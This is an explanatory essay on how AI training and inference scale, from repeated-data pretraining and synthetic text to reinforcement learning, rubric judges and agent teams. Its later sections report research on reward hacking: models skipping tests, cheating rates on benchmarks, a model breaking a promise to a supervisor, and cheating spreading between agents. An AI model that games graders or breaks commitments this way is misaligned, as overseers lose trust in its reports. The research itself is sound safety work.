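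Better training settings let a model benefit from more passes through the same data. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) used smaller batches, so the model read less text before each adjustment of its weights. The noisier adjustments seem to discourage memorisation. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the best number of passes rose from 8 to 20, and then to 32 with further changes such as cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass. But the adjustments must happen one after another, so small batches make training slow. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens would need more than 20 years of training to get near its best result.

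Frontier developers repeat their best sources a few times during training, and have done so since at least 2020, when OpenAI made more than three passes over Wikipedia to train GPT-3. Researchers have demonstrated dozens of passes over a whole training set only at small scale.

### Using more compute on the same data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, training for more epochs or adding parameters eventually made the model worse.

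Their first remedy was stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so the model keeps only patterns that the text repeatedly reinforces. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, loss kept falling as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters. Their second remedy was to train an ensemble of several models separately on the same text and average the models' scores for each possible next token. Each model learns somewhat different patterns because training starts from random weights.

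| Recipe | Best estimated loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The two savings are extrapolations to infinitely large models and ensembles. An actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Running several models for every answer takes a lot of computation, but Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

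A frontier developer is unlikely to get the full saving on its whole training set. The 1.4-billion-parameter models had seven parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would require a model with about 230 trillion parameters. The approach suits scarce, specialised text better. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Part of that gain came from better settings, though. Smaller batches alone raised the score from training on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use them.

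In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gained a little more by also training the model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. They estimate that adding this masking to strong weight decay helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. They also found that strong weight decay removes most of the data-efficiency advantage that earlier studies had reported for diffusion models. The evidence for strong weight decay, ensembles and masking all comes from small-scale experiments.

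### Text written by models

Developers can also have models write training text. A model can rewrite an encyclopedia article in several styles, or produce exercises whose solutions a program checks. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, reported in 2025 that a model trained for ten epochs on original text correctly answered 23.8% of the questions on a test of factual knowledge, while one trained for a single epoch on ten rewrites of the text answered 28.9%.

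Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants AI to learn from its own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They also think the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, text generated by a model can cover only the part of the world that the model already represents.

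Research on model collapse, including a 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, gives the objection some support. When each model learns only from its predecessor's output, rare things disappear. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a million, and a model generates a million sentences to train its successor. Even if the model reproduces the fact at the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of those sentences contains it. The successor then can't learn it, and neither can any later model. Keeping the original text in the training data prevents this loss.

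Kim and colleagues tested such a mixture. They took a 300-million-parameter model trained only on 200 million tokens, had it generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original tokens. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the first. To explain how it improved without any new outside data, Kim and colleagues point to a theory that the new model in effect combines two models, because it starts from new random weights and learns patterns that the first one missed.

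Sutton and Javed have a point about new facts, which a model can't obtain by rewriting old text. But "a big mistake" goes too far, because models normally extract only part of what their training text contains, and synthetic text helps them extract more. BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of an annual report on AI, similarly reports that purely synthetic text can't yet replace real text in pretraining, but that mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster. DeepSeek filters mass-produced, auto-generated pages out of its web data to reduce the risk of collapse, but those pages differ from synthetic text that a developer has designed and checked.

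Frontier developers use synthetic text in the later stages of training, and lvwerra's *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* calls it a cornerstone of those stages. Its use has also begun to spread to pretraining. Kimi K2 is a clear public example, although it was near but not at the frontier.

### Reasoning before predicting ordinary text

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Qingxiu Dong and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere applied reinforcement learning to next-token prediction. The model writes out a chain of thought before predicting how a passage continues, and is rewarded if the prediction matches the real text. Any document can therefore supply checkable problems without people having to write them. The resulting 14-billion-parameter model predicted tokens about as accurately as a related 32-billion-parameter model. But the team started with a model that could already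 reason and used text from competition mathematics, where reasoning helps far more than in a news report or a novel.

The method requires an enormous amount of compute. A model that makes eight attempts at each prediction and writes 1,000 tokens each time generates 8,000 tokens to learn from one. Nesov doubts that this is practical with current compute, but thinks it could relieve the data shortage with the compute available in 2028 to 2030, if it proves useful at all. A more basic objection is that ordinary pretraining already optimises next-token prediction directly, so a larger model or more epochs should lower the loss with less compute. That objection is strong while compute is scarce, but weaker once repeating data has stopped helping, or if the aim is to make the model reason better about every subject rather than to lower the loss. The method has been demonstrated only at small scale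 and on mathematical text. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer who works at OpenAI, was discussing the idea in November 2025, which suggests that OpenAI had not ruled it out.

### The comparison with children

People usually cite children as evidence that it is possible to learn from far less data. BabyLM, a research contest in training models on little text, allows 100 million words, roughly what its organisers estimate a child hears by early adolescence. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 26 trillion words, or 260,000 times BabyLM's limit.

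A network starts from random weights, while a child starts with whatever evolution has supplied. That could include a much better way of learning, but not anything like a trained model's knowledge, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, around a thousandth of the size of V4-Pro. Children also see, touch and act, and get answers when they speak. This surely helps, but children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, so large amounts of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

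The comparison is also unfair because a model is expected to learn dozens of languages, several programming languages and the contents of the web, which no child does. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, makes a narrower comparison, in which a person can learn a new subject from one textbook while a model might need the equivalent of hundreds. An adult reader brings years of earlier learning to that textbook, but a pretrained model has had plenty of preparation too. The gap in efficiency is therefore probably real, though much smaller than a factor of 260,000. It shows that better learning methods are possible, but not how to build them.

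Even a perfectly efficient learner could not learn what nobody has written down. willdepue argues that much useful knowledge sits inside companies or in people's heads, and that developers will have to buy or create it. Frontier AI companies already license private collections and pay experts to write new material, and Anthropic has scanned books. willdepue estimates that data suppliers already take in about $7 billion a year and expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. As data gets more expensive, *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) recommends training on smaller datasets for more epochs, based on its scaling law. Much of the new spending goes on tasks for reinforcement learning, because hard problems with checkable answers are also running short.

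## Reinforcement learning beyond problems with checkable answers

Post-training has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can grade the answers. No program can grade a legal brief or a research plan in the same way. Long projects are also hard to train on, because a single grade at the end gives a model very little to learn from.

### One training step

RLVR repeats four steps thousands of times:

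1. The model writes several answers to one problem, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward r, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software computes each answer's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the others.
4. The software changes the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens in answers with a negative one less probable.

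GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely copied method from DeepSeek, computes the advantage like this:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so each correct answer has a larger effect on the weights when correct answers are rarer.

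If the eight answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the current model solves only some of the time, and each improvement in the model makes some of those problems too easy.

### Why long tasks teach so little

The information in a pass-or-fail result depends on how uncertain the result was. For a success rate p, it is:

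H(p) = −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, a pass-or-fail result gives one bit of information. At 1% it gives about 0.08 bits, and this is the only feedback from a complete attempt at a task, which may run to 100,000 tokens. In pretraining, a model with a loss of 0.8 nats gets about 1.15 bits from every token. This comparison overstates pretraining's advantage, because much of what makes text hard to predict is useless detail, whereas the reward concerns exactly what the developer wants, but the gap is still enormous. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight attempts would also contain no successes, so the model would learn nothing from them.

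GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so training on a successful attempt reinforces its unhelpful steps along with its useful ones. These errors average out over many attempts, but more attempts are needed when each one is longer.

Nathan Lambert's *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a mid-2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, put training episodes at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the episodes that people hoped to train on next at 1 million to 100 million. He was mildly pessimistic about training on these longer tasks from start to finish. He suspected that OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that generates millions of tokens per query, had learned its component skills on shorter tasks, and that the rest of its ability came from prompting and a longer running time. Models have since become able to do much longer tasks, but developers haven't said how much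 of that improvement came from training on whole projects.

### What more compute buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the first large study of how this kind of training responds to compute. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. They tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back, and found that its pass rate R followed an S-curve:

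R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B were 1, a run would make 9% of its eventual gain by a tenth of Cmid and 91% by ten times Cmid.

The study's longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. Many popular adjustments to the method changed only how fast the model approached its performance ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. For example, the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different token probabilities, and doing the last step of that calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked best on a small budget had lower ceilings, so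 laboratories that can only afford small experiments may choose the wrong method.

The ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has expanded since its first version, notes that a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

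It is also hard to predict where gains will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fit the measured range almost perfectly, although only the S-curve flattens out. Extrapolations were highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. A developer considering a run ten times larger would need forecasts that stay reliable over a much wider range.

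Frontier developers have scaled up anyway. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. In December 2026, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, confirmed that a run then under outside evaluation was the company's largest yet by compute, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

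### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

The dispute over what RLVR adds centers on a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. For example, a base model might solve one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second. Its average accuracy would rise from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

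*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On the mathematics test Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it could solve in one test and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. Distillation did widen the range of problems a model could solve, because the student model was trained on reasoning that it would not have produced itself.

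The mathematics of the update makes such narrowing plausible. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which, apart from random noise, an answer's probability π changes in proportion to its present size:

Δπ = η·π·f

Here η is the learning rate, and f measures how much training favours that answer. Training hardly changes the probability of a one-in-a-billion answer, however good it is, because the model almost never writes it. Answers that are already common and correct gain probability at the expense of the rest.

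Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. In their ProRL experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual, and took steps to keep its answers varied. The training covered logic puzzles, science questions and instruction following as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weak, and smaller in mathematics, where it was already strong. The two results therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Yue and colleagues mostly tested models on kinds of problems that had featured heavily in earlier training.

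Later research has not settled the argument. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports Liu's position, using a training curriculum that chooses and orders problems according to what the model can already do. A curriculum can help by supplying problems that the model solves some of the time, so that the advantages in a group are not all zero. On the other side, Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen models. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a set of reading notes, describes an experiment in which rewarding answers at random improved the mathematics scores of Qwen models but not of others. Part of what Yue and colleagues measured may therefore not have been learning from rewards.

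The distinction between new and more reliable abilities also means much less on long tasks, because gains at each step multiply. A base model that gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time would complete the proof about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it would succeed 36% of the time. For practical purposes, completing the proof is a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time. OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 don't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities either, since its models' pretraining improved over the same months.

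### Judges, rubrics and marks for single steps

Where no program can mark an answer, another model can. The usual tool is a rubric, a list of criteria with weights w. A judge model gives each criterion a score s between 0 and 1, and the reward is the weighted average:

r = Σ w(j)·s(j) / Σ w(j)

A rubric for a legal memo might give 5 points for citing the right statute, 3 for addressing the strongest counter-argument and 2 for keeping to the requested length. A memo that misses only the counter-argument earns 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7. The training step is then the same as in mathematics. Partial credit also makes it less likely that all the answers in a group tie, so the model can begin learning before any of its answers earns full marks.

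Frontier developers already use models as judges in training. Anthropic has trained Claude on a model's judgments against written principles since 2022, and OpenAI trained its o-series models partly on scores from a model with access to the company's safety rules. However, these examples concern how models behave and provide little evidence about whether judges can teach expert work. Judging has to be easier than doing, which is true of spotting a missing citation but much less obviously true of telling a good business strategy from a plausible one. The model can also learn any consistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Interconnects still expected developers to return to human preferences after verifiable rewards, because several programs may pass the same tests and choosing between them is then a matter of taste.

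Another approach assigns a reward to each step, so the model learns where an attempt went wrong. Suppose the software restarts an attempt ten times from just before a step and six continuations succeed, but only one in ten succeeds when it restarts from just after the step. The step cut the estimated chance of success from 60% to 10%, so its reward is −0.5. Doing this for 100 steps takes about 1,000 extra partial attempts. Using a model trained to estimate these chances takes less computation, but the model's errors make the rewards less accurate.

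Rewarding only the final answer, at larger scale, worked better in mathematics and code than such step-by-step rewards, which many researchers had expected to drive progress there. DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing its R1 model and reported in 2025 that steps were hard to define and harder to judge. Step rewards may return for tasks so long that the final result carries almost no information, but the public evidence for them so far comes from small experiments.

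Models have also begun to take over some of the supervision of training, as OpenAI says they did for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a related safeguard in which the company tracks signs of misbehaviour across the steps of a reinforcement learning run and uses them in deciding whether to continue or change the run.

### Environments and self-play

To practise, an agent needs an environment, which consists of a task, tools to act with and a way of scoring the outcome. People build many environments by hand, which is expensive. In programming, software can produce them in bulk. A model breaks a working program, the agent tries to repair it, and the program's existing tests are used to score the repair. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek reported automatically generating more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for its V3.2 model, so the technique is in use close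 to the frontier.

Generating tasks is easier than making sure a model learns from them. The start-up Induction Labs instead lets a model choose what to explore. In IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, the company reports that its model reached up to five times as many different situations as one following a fixed strategy. The company then trained a model only on that experience to predict how a computer terminal will respond, and this model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of such predictions. Predicting a terminal's responses is useful for practice, but it is a different skill from using a terminal to get work done.

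In self-play, a model learns by competing with itself or setting itself tasks. Absolute Zero, a 2025 method from Andrew Zhao and colleagues, has one model write small programming puzzles and then solve them, and runs the code to check the answers. The model gets no reward for writing a puzzle that it always solves or never solves. This steers it towards puzzles it sometimes solves, which are the ones GRPO can learn from, without anyone choosing the problems. The weakness is that nothing ties the puzzles to what people need, so the model can keep improving at puzzles nobody cares about. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules define what counts as playing well. For language models, self-play has worked at small scale and in domains where code can check the answers.

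### Reward hacking

All of these methods reward whatever the grader measures. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task, for instance by telling the test software to skip the difficult tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments with small loopholes that language models learned to exploit. It warns that ordinary performance monitoring can miss this, because scores rise whether a model does the task or exploits a loophole.

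Current frontier models differ widely in how often they cheat. On a benchmark of 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan, the cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. So heavy reinforcement learning does not have to produce frequent cheating. But a low rate on a test doesn't show why the model behaves well, and it might do so because it expects to be graded.

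Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model can reward hack out of habit, for example by skipping tests, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as good behaviour is rewarded.

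The team trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other set reversed the two preferences. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = (rate of style X when the grader prefers X and users don't) − (rate of style X when users prefer X and the grader doesn't)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and about zero for one that ignores both.

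They applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap tended to grow during the run, though more on some tests than on others. In another test, the model had to break an explicit promise to a supervisor to complete the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The method also detected a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

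These o3 versions were never released, and safety training might have changed the result. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Both findings could be right, since Olmo probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3, but the evidence for a general trend comes largely from one company's training run.

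### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation predicts that a trait becomes more common if it correlates with success. If, among the eight answers from before, both correct ones and one of the six wrong ones have an overconfident tone, the average of advantage times trait is (2 × 1.73 − 0.58)/8, or +0.36. The positive value means the update makes overconfidence more common, although the checker scored only correctness. Soubki and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes in language models trained with GRPO.

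Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for separating the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, at the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments. A trick that works in one environment out of a hundred gains from 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can gain from all of it. *Physics of RL* had suggested the same using a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become the dominant strategy even if it starts out very rare.

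If that prediction holds at frontier scale, adding more kinds of environment, the usual remedy for narrow skills, has a drawback. The evidence so far comes from a theory and from models smaller than those at the frontier. Apollo Research is now examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, says OpenAI has limited the evaluation to part of one model's training. Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access, Infobae reports.

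### Doubts about the approach

Jerry Tworek, who led much of OpenAI's work on reasoning models before leaving in January 2026, doubts that scaling up this kind of training is enough. Tworek argues that models become good at what they are trained on, and that a model that fails has no good way to update its knowledge from the failure. But a model can already note in its chain of thought what went wrong and try something else, and reinforcement learning strengthens this behaviour. The correction doesn't carry over to the next task, because the weights of a released model stay fixed.

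The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument in December 2025. Companies were paying to build environments that taught models to use web browsers or spreadsheets, one skill at a time, whereas human workers don't have to practice every program they may need. Patel reasoned that if models were about to learn on the job, this advance training would be pointless, and if they weren't, AI that could replace people generally was not close.

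The best reply is that a developer can teach a model a skill once and have it serve millions of users, so the skill can be worth teaching even if the model learns inefficiently. And if the skills include AI research, models could help find the better learning method that Patel thinks is missing. Patel doubted this at the time, but he has since shortened his forecasts considerably, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

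But mathematics may be a poor guide to other sciences. Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* points out that checking a theory can take centuries. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomer Le Verrier inferred an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he predicted. Astronomers tried to explain Mercury's deviations the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist, and general relativity explained the deviations in 1915. A grader trained on the Neptune case to reward such reasoning would have rewarded the wrong answer about Mercury. This is a strong argument against expecting RLVR to produce new theories directly, but a weaker one against using it in the many parts of science where an experiment or calculation gives a quick answer.

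### Learning without human data

In a 2025 essay, David Silver and Rich Sutton responded to the limits of current training by arguing that agents should learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world rather than human judgment of their answers. Silver had led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects at Google DeepMind. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human. Silver and Sutton argued that a system that imitates people inherits their errors. One trained on the thought of a thousand years ago, for example, would have explained physics in religious terms. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on this idea. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

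The strongest objection to learning without human data is that a system that never succeeds has no reward to learn from. In go, one player wins even when both play at random, so each game provides up to one bit of information. A network with random weights that tries to write a working program or design a drug will fail every time, so all its advantages will be zero. Pretraining on human text raises the success rate above zero. Without it, developers would need simulators good enough to practise in and a sequence of tasks from trivial to useful, each just within reach of a system that has mastered the previous one. For general work, learning without human data has therefore only been proposed. Every frontier developer already uses a more modest version, which adds learning from experience to pretraining, wherever answers are easy to check.

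## More computation per question: longer reasoning, parallel attempts and teams of agents

After training, a developer can still improve a model's answers by letting it compute more on each question. Researchers call this test-time compute, and there are three main ways to use it. The model can write a longer chain of thought, checking its work and trying alternatives before it answers. It can make many independent attempts, from which a selection method picks one. Or several copies of the model can divide the task, each working as an agent with its own tools and its own share of the material. Frontier systems use all three. GPT-5 pro already worked in parallel in 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a "max" setting that gives the model more time to reason and an "ultra" setting that runs four agents at once.

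### What a checker is worth

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p = 5%. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts is correct is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 50 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. But most of the 50 answers are wrong, and the user needs some way to recognise a correct one. The table assumes a checker that passes every correct answer and some of the wrong ones, and a user who picks at random from the answers that pass.

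| Wrong answers that pass | Success with 50 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92% | 100% |
| 1% | 80% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% | 34% |
| all (no checker) | 5% | 5% |

With an imperfect checker, extra attempts eventually stop helping, because they add wrong answers that pass as fast as correct ones.

Checking matters just as much within a long task. If a task has 100 steps and each is 99% reliable, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If a checker catches every mistake and the model gets a second try at each failed step, success rises to 99%. If the checker catches only half the mistakes, success rises to 60%.

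The selection method that needs the least computation is a majority vote on the final answer. It works when wrong answers differ from one another, but if 5% of attempts give the correct answer and 20% agree on the same wrong one, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Another option is a verifier, a model that scores answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) stresses that such a model is only a proxy, whose validity depends on how it is trained and used. The best checkers are programs. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof, so the main remaining risk is that someone has formalised the wrong statement.

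In *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, Kaliaperumal (2026) measured the gap between finding a correct answer and selecting it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 58 of 100 school mathematics problems in one attempt. With four attempts per problem, at least one was correct on 79 problems, but a majority vote and a verifier each picked the correct answer on only 62. The improvement from 58 to 62 could be due to chance.

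In practice, attempts at the same task also tend to fail together. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt. If every task had the same chance of success, four attempts would have solved 96%. OpenAI measured 68.7%, so many of the failures must have been on tasks that Sol could rarely or never do. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt, so a better model helped more than three extra tries. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the general point that once the easy problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more compute.

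### Where the curves flatten

In cybersecurity tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds three points, for example, a gain of 30 points takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as many tokens.

Some of these curves are still rising at 100 million tokens. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated cyberattacks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. Newer models also did more with the same budget. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. AISI reports that Anthropic's later Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. In software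 engineering, AISI measured a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

Other curves flatten early. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model reached its plateau within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where agents can verify their own work, for instance by running code, and very little where feedback is missing or late. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy on easy mathematics tests levelled off at moderate budgets because the models had little left to gain. Accuracy on harder tests kept rising for longer, but extra reasoning could not help a model solve problems well beyond its ability.

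More effort can lower a score. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.4% on Frontier-Bench at its second-highest effort setting and 43.3% at the highest. That difference may be noise, though Kaliaperumal suggests that long chains of thought can digress when a problem has a direct solution.

### Training a model to run a team

A majority vote doesn't produce an answer sooner, because the user still waits for a complete attempt, as *ThreadWeaver* (2025) points out. Dividing the work can shorten the wait. In an agent swarm, as *SwarmBench* (2026) defines it, one model, the orchestrator, splits the task, creates subagents as it goes, gives each a role, tools and a subtask, and combines their reports.

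Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to do this through reinforcement learning, and describes the method in the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are fixed copies from earlier in training, and the training software treats their reports like the output of any other tool. This avoids having to work out whether the orchestrator or a subagent deserves the credit for a correct answer. The reward has three terms:

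r = λ1·r(parallel) + λ2·r(finish) + r(performance)

The performance term scores the final result. The parallel term rewards creating subagents, because without it the orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself. The finish term rewards completed subtasks, because the parallel term alone would invite reward hacking, with the orchestrator creating many subagents that have nothing useful to do. Moonshot gradually reduces λ1 and λ2, the weights on the parallel and finish terms, to zero, so that eventually only the final result is rewarded.

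Moonshot also limits the length of a run in critical steps, which count only the slowest subagent at each stage:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps), summed over stages

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then need 20, 30 and 50 steps, the stage counts as 51 steps instead of 101. A fourth subagent lowers that count only if it takes over part of the 50-step job.

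| Test | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find information) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (broad information gathering) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also cut the waiting time to reach a given score by a factor of 3 to 4.5, although total computation can go up. The BrowseComp result overstates the benefit of teamwork. A single agent on a long search reaches the limit of how much text it can read at once. When Moonshot let the single agent discard old material, it scored 74.9%, which removes most of the swarm's 17.8-point advantage.

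Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the maximum number of subagents from 100 to 300 and the maximum number of tool calls from 1,500 to more than 4,000, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. These higher limits don't show that 300 subagents do better than 100. With GPT-5.6 Sol, moving from one agent to four raised the score from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp. OpenAI says the four agents also finished sooner but used more tokens.

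Frontier systems thus use teams of agents, but there is much less public evidence about how to train them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey from May, found that Kimi was the only industrial system whose developer had disclosed training the orchestrator this way.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A typical cheat was to return the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

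When working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Accepted cheats then spread quickly. Of the agents that found one in the record, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

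Catching a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests two explanations, that agents treat acceptance as permission and that they learn a working method from the record. The second would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

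Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, a single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

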